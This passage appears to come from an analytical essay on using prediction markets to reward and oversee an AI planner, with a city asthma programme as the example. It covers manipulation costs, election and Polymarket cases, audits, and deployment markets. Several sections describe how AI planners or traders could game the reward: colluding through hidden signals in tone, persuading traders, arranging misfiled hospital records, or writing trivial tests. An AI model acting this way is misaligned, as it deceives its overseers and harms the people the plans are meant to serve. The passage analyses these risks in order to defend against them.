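Keeping it to 1 cent requires a k of 50, so with one settlement in 1,000, the trader's score would need a multiplier of 50,000. Ordinary training on accuracy gives a trader no reason to value the planner's reward. But if both systems began as one model that already had that preference, they might recognise each other's writing and act on it. The loan experiment showed that a model can pass information through tone alone.

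*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about copies of a model trading with each other. It used one language model as both market maker and trader. The market maker answered a question with a probability and its reasons, and the trader then wrote the argument it predicted would move that probability furthest. This continued for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three probabilities were within 20 points of each other.

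Models from Alibaba's Qwen family gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the subject. OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models gained less, and both families got slightly worse on questions about justice. Medium-sized models tended to benefit most, perhaps because larger ones had less room to improve.

These results support AI markets less than they may seem to. The trader had to move the price and lost nothing if its argument was misleading. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not test deceptive traders or pair different models. Their baseline was the market maker's first answer, so part of the gain may have come from letting it reconsider. All the questions also had known answers, unlike questions about future asthma admissions.

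A developer can reduce the risk by using traders from several unrelated model families and having another system rewrite each plan in a standard format before anyone prices it. Rewriting removes tone and hidden signals, although it may also remove details that matter. To check for favouritism, the developer could build two planners and two traders from two different models and have each trader price both planners' work:

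| | Plans by planner 1 | Plans by planner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader built from the same model as planner 1 | 62 cents | 50 cents |
| Trader built from the same model as planner 2 | 52 cents | 49 cents |

In this example, the first trader pays 10 cents more than the second for planner 1's plans but only 1 cent more for planner 2's. The 9-cent difference could come from collusion, a hidden signal or an innocent shared belief. People can't tell which from the prices alone, but they could trade a sample of planner 1's plans to find out which trader is closer. Until then, the developer should not use the first trader's prices to reward planner 1.

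## Protecting the price against trades meant to move it

Anyone who benefits from a high price can try to raise it by buying. A developer whose funding depends on its planner's results could push up the prices of the planner's plans. The company that makes the inhalers in plan B could push up that plan's price to get it adopted, and a rival could push it down. If the planner had an account at the exchange, it could learn to bet on its own plans.

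The forum post *Manipulation resistance of futarchy* points out that traders with no stake in a decision pay at most what a share is worth, while someone who gains privately from the decision will pay more. Hanson answers that other traders will counter the manipulation. The post asks how that would work in practice, which depends on how much the manipulator loses and who is there to profit from the loss.

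### What it costs to move a price

Suppose a plan has an even chance of success and trades at a correct 50 cents, with a logarithmic market maker and b at $1,000. Buying about 405 "Yes" shares moves the price to 60 cents and costs $223. Those shares pay $203 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose about $20 if nobody trades back. In general, if the true chance is p and the manipulator moves the price from p to r, the expected loss is

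b × [p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

| Price after the push | Money needed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | $105 | $5 |
| 60 cents | $223 | $20 |
| 70 cents | $511 | $87 |
| 80 cents | $916 | $223 |

Doubling a small price change roughly quadruples the average loss, so small distortions cost very little. The money needed to move the price and the average loss are both proportional to b. With b at $10,000, a trader needs $2,231 to move the price to 60 cents and loses $204 on average.

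Traders who bet against a manipulator make it more expensive to keep the price away from the true chance. Someone who knows that the true chance is 50% can buy "No" shares for $182, return the price to 50 cents and expect to gain the $20 that the manipulator lost. The manipulator can push the price up again, but loses another $20 on average each time. To hold the price at 60 cents, the manipulator must buy a "Yes" share for every "No" share that others buy, and lose an average of 10 cents on each. If others buy 5,000 "No" shares, the manipulator must spend another $3,000 and loses another $500 on average.

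The market maker is a weak defence against manipulation when nobody trades against the manipulator. Suppose the city adopts whichever plan has the higher price, plan A trades at 55 cents, and plan B trades at a correct 45. The inhaler company earns $50,000 if the city adopts plan B. With b at $1,000, the company can push plan B to 56 cents by spending $223 on shares, and it loses about $24 of that on average. For the average loss to equal the $50,000 gain, b would have to be about $2 million, and the sponsor could then lose $1.4 million.

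These losses also depend on the contract settling. If only one training contract in 1,000 settles and the exchange refunds the rest, the $20 loss becomes 2 cents on average. Because of the refund problem, pushing down a plan's price can cost nothing if the city then rejects the plan.

### How manipulators can pay for research

A manipulator's losses go to whoever corrects the price, which could make the market more accurate. If a plan is correctly priced at 50 cents, a trader who spends $8 on an AI forecast cannot profit from it. If a manipulator has pushed the price to 60 cents, the same forecast is worth about $20. Traders who expect manipulation therefore have more reason to investigate, and they may also find honest pricing mistakes.

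*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this argument mathematically. The manipulator cares about the squared distance between the market price and a target price. Other traders do not know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average target has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the manipulation makes informed trading more profitable, so more traders become informed and the average price can become more accurate.

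The argument depends on informed traders getting paid. If each contract has only one chance in 20 of settling, the $20 profit shrinks to $1 on average, and the $8 forecast is no longer worth buying. A manipulator could then distort prices without attracting anyone to correct them.

### Attacks in laboratories and elections

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The researchers told half of them one amount it would not pay, and told the rest the other amount it would not pay. No trader knew the answer alone, but together they had enough information to work it out. In some markets, certain traders also had an incentive to distort the price, but they had little success.

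*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which adding a second trader also eliminated manipulation. Traders manipulated a conditional market only when they were alone in it and its price settled the decision. The researchers suggest that choosing by lottery, which adds noise to the decision, may be unnecessary when traders compete. The asthma planner would still need the lottery to remove selection bias.

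A manipulator can do harm even if the price stays accurate. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were present, and that suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies. A training update has the opposite weakness, because it uses every price it receives, whether or not the price has been manipulated.

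Election markets provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines two sudden falls in the price of contracts on George W. Bush's re-election on the exchange TradeSports in 2004. In September, the price fell 13 points and took about 45 minutes to recover. In October, one investor's sales drove it from 54 to 10 within minutes, but three minutes after the attack ended, it was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level.

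The October attack may have succeeded as publicity, since it involved about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000. An attack on a planner's reward could also succeed within minutes if the developer recorded the price during the attack.

Rhode and Strumpf also examined New York's election betting from 1880 to 1944, when party operatives bet openly and newspapers often accused them of distorting the odds. After alleged attacks in presidential races, prices usually returned to their earlier range within days. When they included state and city races, the effect of alleged Democratic attacks was still visible after five days, which suggests that local markets were easier to distort. However, newspaper accusations are not proof that anybody manipulated the odds.

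In their third study, an experiment, one of the researchers made 11 planned investments in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, during the 2000 presidential campaign. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones stock index determined which candidate to back. The investments totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading, and took place late in the evening, when few people were watching. Half the average effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

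Iowa had two markets tied to the same votes, one on who would win the popular vote and one on each candidate's share of it. When the researcher attacked only one, the other's prices barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the attack for news. The city could compare its asthma contract with one that pays on a sliding scale. If only the first contract's price jumps, someone should investigate before the planner receives its reward.

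### Small pushes that lasted for months

A much larger experiment found that distortions can persist. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 markets on Manifold into three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 5 in the second, creating a 10-point gap between them, and left the third group alone.

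| Time after the bets | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The average market had 27 traders when the researchers bet. In markets with at least the median number of traders, a third of the gap disappeared in a week, compared with 17% in the others. When Metaculus had the same question, 47% of the gap disappeared in a week, compared with 23% when it did not. That difference was only weakly significant, and the researchers had not assigned questions to Metaculus at random.

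Manifold's traders used a currency they could donate to charity but not cash out. The researchers therefore repeated the test in 110 markets with a currency worth about a dollar a unit, moving each price by 4 points. The average bet cost $15.72. The gap shrank, perhaps faster than before, but was still visible six days later.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders dislike risk and disagree about the event. Buying "No" shares exposes sceptics to more risk, so they stop before undoing the whole push. In a simulation with 11 traders, trading reversed only about 40% of a push from 50% to 55%. Some traders may also treat the new price as evidence and change their own estimates. If every trader adopts the market price as their own estimate, the push never reverses.

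That may explain why the Manifold distortions lasted longer than the election attacks. A drop from 54 to 10 without news is suspicious, while a rise from 50 to 55 could easily reflect something another trader knows. The Iowa experiment was also too small to rule out a slight lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary bet sizes.

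When traders learn from the price, someone who only wants money can also profit by moving it. With b at $1,000, a trader could push a correct price from 50 to 60 cents at an average loss of $20. If others took the move as news and raised the price to 65, the first trader could return it to 50 at an average gain of $47, for an expected net profit of $27.

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) studies this problem for traders who forecast more than once. When their information follows certain standard distributions, forecasting honestly and promptly is their best strategy under the logarithmic rule only if their information is not too closely correlated, and it is never best under the quadratic rule. Ban proposes discounting a forecast's score more the later a trader makes it. This makes honest, prompt forecasting the best strategy unless the traders' information is perfectly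 correlated, as it might be for identical AI traders reading the same documents. The discount also gives traders less reason to look for information that becomes available late.

### Why a reward market is easier to attack

The Iowa markets had about 1,000 active traders concentrating on one election. A developer with 100,000 plans would struggle to find even 27 traders for each plan, the average for a Manifold market. Copies of one AI system could serve as the missing traders, but if one copy believed a false price, the others probably would too.

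Slow settlement is a more basic problem. Suppose a manipulator raises the price of a five-year contract from a correct 50 cents to 60. Buying "No" shares until the price returns to 50 earns an average of about 11%, far less than the 27.6% from a safe investment over the same period. If bets earn no interest, the false price could last for years even if everyone knew it was false. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded very long markets from their main experiment, partly because these were unrepresentative, and noted that they might be relatively easy to manipulate.

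The manipulator's interest in the result may also be large compared with the market. Bettors in New York wagered about $158 million, in year-2000 dollars, on the 1916 presidential election, more than twice what the campaigns spent. In the asthma example, by contrast, the manipulator has a $50,000 interest in the result, and $223 is enough to move the market price by more than 10 cents.

A learned price model makes the attack even more valuable. Suppose the model learns from 200 human markets with b at $10,000, and 20 of them concern plans with new inhalers. The inhaler company could raise the price in all 20 from 50 to 60 cents and lose an average of about $4,100 in total if every contract settled. The model might then overprice inhaler plans among the 100,000 plans it evaluates, including ones the company has never seen.

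### Persuading traders instead of paying them

A planner can move its price without having an account or spending money, because it writes the document that traders read. *Issues with Futarchy* cites a result in which the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. Under that result, if traders with 40% of the money come to believe that a plan has a 75% chance, while the rest still believe 50%, the price could be about 60 cents.

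Training would compare many descriptions of the same plan and reinforce whichever got the highest price. A planner that could also contact traders might learn to focus on the richest, since their opinions would move the price most.

AI readers are already vulnerable to persuasion. In the earlier tests of AI judges and forecasters, confident models persuaded other models to abandon correct answers, and a false news summary misled a trained model. Those tests used small or older models, and neither measured how much human traders with money at stake would overpay for a misleading plan. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest studying whether comments can move market prices, but their experiments tried to move prices only with trades.

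Traders have a reason to expose false claims. Someone who finds a flaw in a claim can buy "No" shares, publish the flaw, and make money as the price falls. But this also rewards anyone who can invent a convincing flaw, so the market needs a way to check both the claims and the alleged flaws.

One check is to give the plan to two separate groups of traders. The first reads the planner's full case, and the second reads a factual summary that reviewers have verified. If the first group pays 65 cents and the second 55, the difference could come from persuasive writing or from useful details that the summary leaves out. Reviewers should look for those details and add any they can verify to the summary. Until the prices agree, the planner should be paid the lower one.

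### Comparing the defences

The table compares five defences using a contract with a true value of 50 cents and b at $1,000.

| Defence | Effect on a manipulator | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each trader to $100 | Reaching 60 cents takes three accounts | One honest trader can bring the price back only to 54 cents |
| Disclose traders' interests | Others can discount biased trades | People with useful private knowledge may stay away |
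| Average the price over 24 hours | A 10-cent push lasting one hour adds 0.4 cents | Late news has too little effect |
| Raise b to $10,000 | The average loss rises from $20 to $204 | The sponsor can lose $6,931 instead of $693 |
| Keep the planner away from trading and traders | It cannot buy its own price or lobby traders | Outsiders can still trade, and the plan can still mislead |

The first step should be to separate the planner from the traders, which takes little effort. The planner should have no trading account, no money and no way to communicate with traders except through its plan. The developer's staff should not trade either. A planner and AI traders built from the same model could still collude, so the checks described earlier are also needed.

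How well position limits work depends on how many honest traders there are. The Iowa exchange limited people to $500, yet its prices recovered from attempts to move them because others were ready to trade. With few traders, a limit may restrict those correcting the price more than those attacking it, especially if an AI system can open accounts under several names. *Issues with Futarchy* adds that very low limits could worsen the bias that makes long shots too expensive.

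Disclosure works best against people who trade so that others will copy them. If everyone knows that the inhaler company gains from plan B, traders have little reason to take its purchases as evidence that the plan will work. New York's newspapers published the names and stakes of many bettors, and the odds still predicted elections well. An independent forecast might also help by giving traders something besides the price to learn from, as Metaculus may have done for Manifold.

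Averaging protects against brief attacks like those on TradeSports, but not when prices recover slowly, as they did on Manifold. Three quarters of the original price gap remained there after a week, so a one-week average would have kept even more of it. Longer averages also include older information. If good news raises a plan's true value from 40 to 70 cents on the last day of a week, the weekly average is only 44 cents.

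A larger subsidy makes it more expensive both to manipulate the price and to correct it. Returning the price from 60 to 50 cents costs $182 with b at $1,000 and $1,823 with b at $10,000. For this reason, Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price push of a given size to last longer in a very large market if other traders dislike risk or have limited funds. A developer who increases the subsidy should also make sure that several independent traders have enough money to respond.

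The developer can test these defences by attacking its own markets. It could secretly raise the price by 5 cents in 100 randomly chosen markets and lower it by 5 cents in another 100, then compare the two groups' average prices a week later. With prices near 50 cents and b at $1,000, this would tie up about $21,000 and lose about $1,000 on average if every contract settled. The developer should keep prices from these markets out of training. If most of the 10-cent gap between the groups remains, it should find more independent traders before using the market as a reward.

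## Preventing gain from changing the measured outcome

Someone who can't keep a false price in place can try to change the outcome to match it. If the company that makes plan B's inhalers has bought "Yes" shares, it can press hospitals to admit fewer people, and the shares may then pay out even though other traders had good reason to doubt the plan. This is outcome manipulation, which means changing the event or its measurement to gain from the contract or the reward. A developer can't prevent it by forbidding all influence on the outcome, because the planner's job is to change how many people are hospitalised with asthma.

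### Three ways to reach 48

The table shows one honest plan and two versions with something added. The prices are those that well-informed traders would pay.

| Plan | Residents' health | Hospital records | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair damp homes | Better | Correct | $0.55 |
| The same repairs, and hospitals file some asthma patients under other illnesses | Better by the same amount | Wrong | $0.80 |
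| The same repairs, and ambulance crews leave more asthma patients at home | Worse for the people left behind | Correct | $0.75 |

Traders pay 25 cents more for the misfiling plan because the contract is more likely to pay out. Farquhar and colleagues warned against using traders as overseers because of this danger.

The extra 25 cents also counts against the honest plans. Suppose the planner writes four plans for one city, three honest ones priced at 55 cents and one that includes misfiling priced at 80. The average is about 61 cents, so a training method that scores each plan against that average will discourage all three honest plans.

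The two added tricks need different checks. Rereading patient files would expose the misfiling but not the ambulance policy, because hospitals would correctly record everyone they admitted. Counting asthma deaths might expose the ambulance policy but not the misfiling, because misfiling doesn't change how patients are treated. The developer also can't rely on looking for bad intentions, because a planner might propose new hospital software for good reasons. If the software happened to miss some asthma cases, the price would rise as much as if the planner had intended it.

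### The return on forcing a rare event

Traders can also change the outcomes they bet on. In 2003 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a market on events such as assassinations and terrorist attacks. According to the forum post *What are prediction markets?*, the agency cancelled it within 24 hours of press coverage, after critics objected that people could profit by helping to cause the events.

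Ordinary contracts pay far more for causing a rare event than for preventing one. If a contract on whether the city's asthma clinic will burn down trades at 5 cents, an arsonist who buys "Yes" and sets the fire gets back 20 times the stake. A guard who buys "No" at 95 cents and protects the clinic gets back about 1.05 times.

The arsonist can't buy unlimited shares at 5 cents, because buying raises the price. With a logarithmic market maker, a trader who can guarantee an event priced at p can gain at most

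b × ln(1/p)

from the market maker. With b at $10,000, that is about $30,000 for the arsonist and $513 for the guard.

In the asthma market, the possible gains from forcing success and forcing failure are closer. At 55 cents, a trader who can guarantee that plan A succeeds could gain up to about $6,000, and one who can guarantee that it fails could gain about $8,000. Failure is probably much easier to arrange, since delaying a few building contractors might be enough. The deployment lottery increases the possible gains because it needs a b of about $200,000 to keep traders interested. If the lottery then picks plan A, a trader holding "No" shares could have up to $160,000 to gain from sabotage and five years to carry it out. A larger subsidy therefore makes changing the outcome more profitable, even though it also makes the price more expensive to move.

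### Making the returns equal

The 2017 post that treated a futarchy as an agent proposes two changes to the contract. The first requires anyone who bets on an unlikely event to set aside extra money, which they get back whatever happens. For a price p below 50 cents, this reserve is

1 − 2p

At a price of 5 cents, the reserve is 90 cents, so a "Yes" share on the fire costs 95 cents. It pays $1.90 if the clinic burns down and 90 cents if it doesn't. An arsonist who buys shares and burns down the clinic therefore doubles their money, instead of multiplying it by 20 as they would without the reserve.

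With the reserve, small changes in probability earn the same return in both directions. Someone who raises or lowers the chance of a fire by x expects to gain x on an outlay of 1 − p. A change of one percentage point therefore returns about 1%, whereas raising the chance by one point would return 20% under the ordinary contract. But the arsonist can raise the chance by 95 points, while the guard can lower it by only 5, so forcing the event still earns much more than preventing it.

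Under the second change, the guard pays 5 cents towards a "No" share and borrows the other 90. If the clinic survives, the share pays $1, and the guard repays the loan and keeps 10 cents. If the clinic burns down, the guard gets nothing and still owes 90 cents.

| | Ordinary contract | With a reserve | With a reserve and a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsonist causes the fire | 5 cents becomes $1 | 95 cents becomes $1.90 | 95 cents becomes $1.90 |
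| Guard prevents the fire | 95 cents becomes $1 | 95 cents becomes $1 | 5 cents becomes 10 cents |

With both changes, forcing an outcome exactly doubles the trader's money, whichever outcome it is and whatever the price.

Outside lenders can cancel the reserve's effect. The 90 cents always comes back, so a lender can safely advance it for a small fee. The arsonist again puts up only 5 cents and has about $1 left after repaying the loan. The post suggests using the arsonist's reserve to fund the guard's loan, on the theory that lenders will hesitate if the reserve is at risk.

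That doesn't protect the scheme in this example, because an outside lender would be repaid whether or not the clinic burns down. If the clinic survives, the guard's repayment restores the reserve. If it burns down and the guard can't repay, the arsonist still collects the $1 that the two of them put in, which is enough to repay the lender. The guard's default would reduce the arsonist's profit, but if the guard repays, the arsonist's 5 cents again grows twentyfold.

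The reserve also discourages honest warnings. A fire inspector who thinks the chance of a fire is 10% would normally expect to double their money by buying at 5 cents. With the reserve, the expected return is about 5%, while a safe investment would earn 27.6% over five years, so the inspector would have no financial reason to correct the price.

### Paying traders to want success

The post also mentions tilting the returns towards events that people want, but doesn't work out how. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this kind of payment. In the paper's terms, a mechanism is "principal-aligned" if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that harm the sponsor. In one of its examples, a company runs an internal market on a product launch, and an employee could profit from sabotaging the product.

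The bonus that stops a single forecaster from steering the city towards a worse plan can also remove the gain from sabotage. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster who knows that plan A has a 55% chance of meeting the target expects to score about 0.75, while one who secretly ruins the plan and forecasts certain failure scores 1. A bonus of one point for meeting the target raises the honest forecaster's expected score to about 1.30 and leaves the saboteur's score at 1.

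Because the bonus cancels out in a market, the city would have to pay it to every trader separately. Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism costs the sponsor more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of traders. At $10,000 a point, bonuses for 50 traders could cost $500,000. They would also give all 50 traders a reason to help falsify a success.

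Zero-sum scoring, which Hudson designed to stop forecasters from steering a decision, doesn't solve this problem. It cancels any gain from making the world more predictable for everyone, but a forecaster who can act may gain by making the world match their own forecast. Suppose one forecaster reports 95% for plan A and another reports 55%. If the first then falsifies the records so that the city appears to meet its target, they win 0.20 points from the second.

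The personal burden of acting may prevent some manipulation. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed. In each round, both decide how hard to work and then update the market forecast. When hard work brings its own burden or reward within a certain range, both work as they would without the market and forecast honestly. When hard work is no more burdensome than slacking off, they may slack off and misreport.

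This result covers two people over two or four rounds, so it doesn't show that large markets are safe. But it suggests keeping traders' possible winnings small compared with what they would lose by interfering. A hospital clerk who alters records risks dismissal and prosecution, but an AI trader with access to the same records may face no comparable penalty. If so, the reassuring result would not apply to it.

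It also helps if some of the people who determine the outcome stay out of the market. In Chakraborty and Das's model in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, traders can affect the event they bet on. Prices can remain informative when some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade, but the model also has equilibria in which traders collude.

### Interference in real markets

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had struck near the town of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a $14 million contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, according to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*. People who appeared to be bettors pressed Fabian to say that what had landed was a fragment of an Israeli interceptor, which would have helped "No" to win. In *Gamblers trying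 to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, Fabian (2026) described the death threats that followed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the threats frightened the reporter enough that he considered revising the story, and that at least one bettor offered him a share of the profits. He stood by his report and went to the police. The people pressing him might have changed the outcome of the bet by getting one reporter to change his account, even though they could not change where the missile had landed.

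The following month, French authorities began investigating possible tampering with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket was using that station's readings alone to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris. On the evening of 15 April, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) describes an earlier spike on 6 April, after which a bettor won $14,000.

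The French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the airport police about tampering, but the reports did not establish who or what caused the spikes. NPR (2026) traced talk of a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer to online forums. Any tampering could have harmed people with no part in the bet, because the airport relies on those readings to operate safely.

Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport, which left the contract dependent on one sensor. Using the middle reading from three stations would have been safer. If two stations recorded 17°C and somebody heated the third to 22°C, the contract would still settle at 17°C.

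Unlike election bettors, some people who bet on the price of bitcoin can move it by trading bitcoin. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that lengthening bitcoin contracts from five minutes to 15 largely removed suspicious trading. The Stanford researchers also proposed settling on an average price. The asthma contract already counts admissions over a whole year, so nobody could change the result in one evening, but a sustained change in record-keeping would still change it.

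Astral Codex Ten objects that stories like these mean little without a base rate, since Polymarket settles about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000. It also points out that the money at stake is often trivial to the person who controls the outcome. Brian Armstrong, the billionaire who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet he would or wouldn't say. The market was worth about $50,000, and he later described the stunt as trolling.

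The objection is fair for betting markets as a whole, but the known cases are only those that somebody noticed. *What are prediction markets?* describes how the basketball player Jontay Porter left a game early, claiming an injury, so that he and his associates would win bets on his poor performance. According to the post, the league caught him only because a betting site noticed unusually heavy betting. The rate is also low because most bettors can't influence whatever settles their contract, whereas an AI planner writes instructions for the hospitals that produce the asthma figures.

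AI systems can learn to weaken the tests that determine their reward, as the model in Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment did when it wrote trivial tests for its own program. In the asthma example, a planner with a price reward is rewarded before the health statistics office counts anything, but AI traders are scored on the office's count. The developer should therefore isolate the traders from the office's systems at least as carefully as it isolates the planner.

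### Auditing the record

If 2,600 of the city's 500,000 residents go into hospital with asthma, misfiling 200 of them reduces the recorded rate from 52 to 48 per 10,000. Suppose those 200 are among 4,000 patients filed under other breathing illnesses. An auditor who rereads 60 of those files at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one misfiled patient. One misfiled patient could be an honest mistake, so the auditor needs a larger sample to correct the count. With 600 files, the estimate of 200 would have a standard error of about 36.

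Let d be the chance that the audit corrects the figure before the contract settles. The misfiling plan would then trade at

0.55d + 0.80(1 − d)

If the chance of detection, d, is 80%, the price is 60 cents, which is 5 cents more than the honest plan. Correction alone can't make misfiling unprofitable, because a failed attempt carries no penalty. The city could make the contract pay zero whenever auditors found deliberate misfiling. The price would then be 0.80(1 − d), which is below 55 cents if d is more than about 31%. However, "No" holders could profit by misfiling patients themselves and making sure the auditors noticed.

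A better method is to keep paying on the corrected figure and open a second market on whether auditors will find deliberate misfiling. This market might trade at 80 cents for the dishonest plan and 4 cents for the honest one. If the developer deducts half of this price from the planner's reward, the planner earns 20 cents for the dishonest plan and 53 cents for the honest one. People could still plant evidence to win the second market, but doing so would not change the payout on the plan.

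None of this affects the ambulance plan, because its records are correct. Auditors can also be pressured as Fabian was, so the city should have two teams work separately and keep the auditors' names private until they finish.

### Using measures the planner can't tailor

To deal with the ambulance plan, the city could set targets for four measures: admissions, asthma deaths, missed school days and a survey of residents' breathing. A public draw after year five would pick the measure that settles the contract. If the honest plan has a 55% chance of meeting each target, it still trades at 55 cents. Misfiling improves only the chance of meeting the admissions target, so the misfiling plan's price falls from 80 cents to 61. If leaving patients at home reduces the chance of meeting each of the other three targets to 40%, the ambulance plan's price falls from 75 cents to 49.

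The planner might eventually find a separate trick for each measure, which would bring the price back up. The draw also weakens the reward for a good plan that improves only one of the four measures.

Keeping the measure completely secret would make tailoring harder, but traders can't price a contract without knowing what it pays on. They would have to guess the measure, as they guess how judges will rule on a disputed contract. A city can instead publish the measure and leave the sample undecided. If officials choose 1,000 residents for the breathing survey only after year five, nobody can coach or bribe those residents in advance. An AI system that broke into the city's computers before then would not find the list, because it would not exist yet.

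### Limiting access to the outcome

The planner should have no access to hospital records, the statistics office or the people who run them. Reviewers should also remove any part of a plan that changes how hospitals diagnose, file or report asthma, unless auditors can still work out the figure under the old rules. These measures would stop the obvious version of the misfiling plan, but not a plan that rewards hospital managers for lower admissions and leaves them to think of misfiling themselves.

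Hospital record-keepers and staff at the statistics office should not trade. Extending the ban to everyone who can affect the outcome would remove many of the most useful traders, including the pharmacist. Limits on winnings are a compromise for people who know a lot but can change the result only slightly.

Limits on stakes are less reliable than limits on winnings. *How much danger should we accept from prediction markets?* estimates that an infected trader could make about $15,000 from a Kalshi contract on the number of measles cases by spreading the disease to 200 people. The contract seemed to have a limit of $25,000 per member. At a price of 5 cents, a $100 stake can win $1,900. A $500 limit on winnings would restrict a trader at that price to a stake of about $26.

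Several people can still pool their limits. Di and colleagues also point out that trade limits can prevent honest traders from revealing everything they know.

### Leaving some effects out of the reward

The developer can also exclude particular causal paths from the planner's objective. A plan can change recorded admissions by changing residents' health or by changing how hospitals file patients. To exclude the second path, the developer would base the planner's reward on what recorded admissions would have been if hospitals had kept filing patients as before. The misfiling plan would then earn 55 cents, the same as the honest plan. Unlike MONA, which excludes later rewards, this method excludes an effect that traders have already included in today's price.

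Traders can price this only if the contract pays on someone's estimate of the figure under the old practices, so the method depends on the audit. The method also makes the planner indifferent to the records, so it would lose nothing if its plan accidentally ruined the city's record-keeping.

Some changes can't be assigned to one path. A new clinic that diagnoses asthma more accurately would help patients and also change the count, so excluding its effect on diagnosis could remove part of the reward for good work. The ambulance plan would keep its price of 75 cents because it changes what happens to patients.

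The table compares each plan's price under these defences, assuming that the audit corrects the count 80% of the time and the developer can estimate the excluded effect exactly.

| Defence | Repairs only | Repairs and misfiling | Repairs and fewer ambulance trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 cents | 80 cents | 75 cents |
| Audit | 55 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |
| One of four measures, drawn by lot | 55 cents | 61 cents | 49 cents |
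| Filing practices excluded | 55 cents | 55 cents | 75 cents |
| Audit and draw together | 55 cents | 56 cents | 49 cents |

The audit and the draw work well together, but misfiling still earns an extra cent, which may be enough for training to reinforce it over thousands of updates. Deducting part of the audit-findings market's price from the reward would remove that advantage.

The developer can check whether traders expect false records by running two contracts on each plan, one that pays on the published count and one that pays on the auditors' corrected count, and comparing their prices as soon as trading closes. If the prices are 80 and 55 cents, traders expect false records to add 25 cents to the payout. If traders expect the auditors to miss the misfiling, both contracts will trade near 80 cents and the comparison won't reveal it. The developer should therefore also hire people to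 write plans with known tricks, put those plans through the whole process and see whether any earn more than the honest versions.

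## Using conditional markets to decide whether a system is deployed

Suppose the developer has finished training the asthma planner and wants to offer it to 200 cities. It could release the planner on 1 March or spend at least six more months testing it. A pair of conditional markets could inform that choice, or even make it, without anyone using the prices for training. One contract would cover release:

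> This contract pays $1 if the planner causes a serious incident within two years of its release on 1 March, and nothing otherwise. If the developer does not release the planner on 1 March, the exchange refunds all trades.

The other would cover delay:

> This contract pays $1 if the developer waits at least six months and the planner then causes a serious incident within two years of its release. It pays nothing if there is no such incident, or if the developer has not released the planner after 18 months. If the developer releases the planner on 1 March, the exchange refunds all trades.

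A serious incident could be defined as a death, or at least ten hospital admissions, that an independent panel attributes to the planner's advice. Both contracts cover the two years after release. If they ended on the same date instead, a six-month delay would leave only 18 months in which an incident could occur. For a planner with a steady 8% risk over two years, the delay contract would then trade at about 6 cents, even if the extra testing had not made the planner any safer.

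Suppose the release contract trades at 8 cents and the delay contract at 5. Delay will usually look safer, since a planner that nobody uses cannot hurt anyone, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much extra risk is acceptable. If a serious incident would cost $100 million and cities would gain $2 million from having the planner six months earlier, the developer can accept up to 2 percentage points of extra risk. The prices here differ by 3 points, so the developer should wait.

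The exchange would have to pay interest on these bets. Otherwise the cost of tying up money for two years would keep both prices at about 9 cents or higher, and they would not show the difference between 8% and 5%.

### Deep markets with a short record

A developer makes few release decisions, so it can afford a large subsidy for each. With b at $1 million and an opening price of 5 cents, the market maker could lose at most about $3 million in total, since only one of the two markets will settle. That is less than half the $6.9 million at risk in 100,000 small training markets. A trader who discovers that the risk from release is 8% rather than 5% could expect to earn about $8,100 if the release goes ahead, which might pay for a week or two of a specialist's research.

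It would take a long time to learn whether the prices were accurate. Suppose a developer releases 20 systems, each priced at 5 cents, which implies a 5% risk of a serious incident. If the prices are right, about one system will have a serious incident. If the true risk is 10%, there is a 39% chance that at most one will. At two releases a year, collecting even this weak evidence would take a decade.

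Contracts on minor incidents in the first three months would settle sooner and more often. Their results could show which traders understand the planner's everyday mistakes, though those traders might be no better than others at forecasting a rare disaster.

### Advice, veto or binding rule

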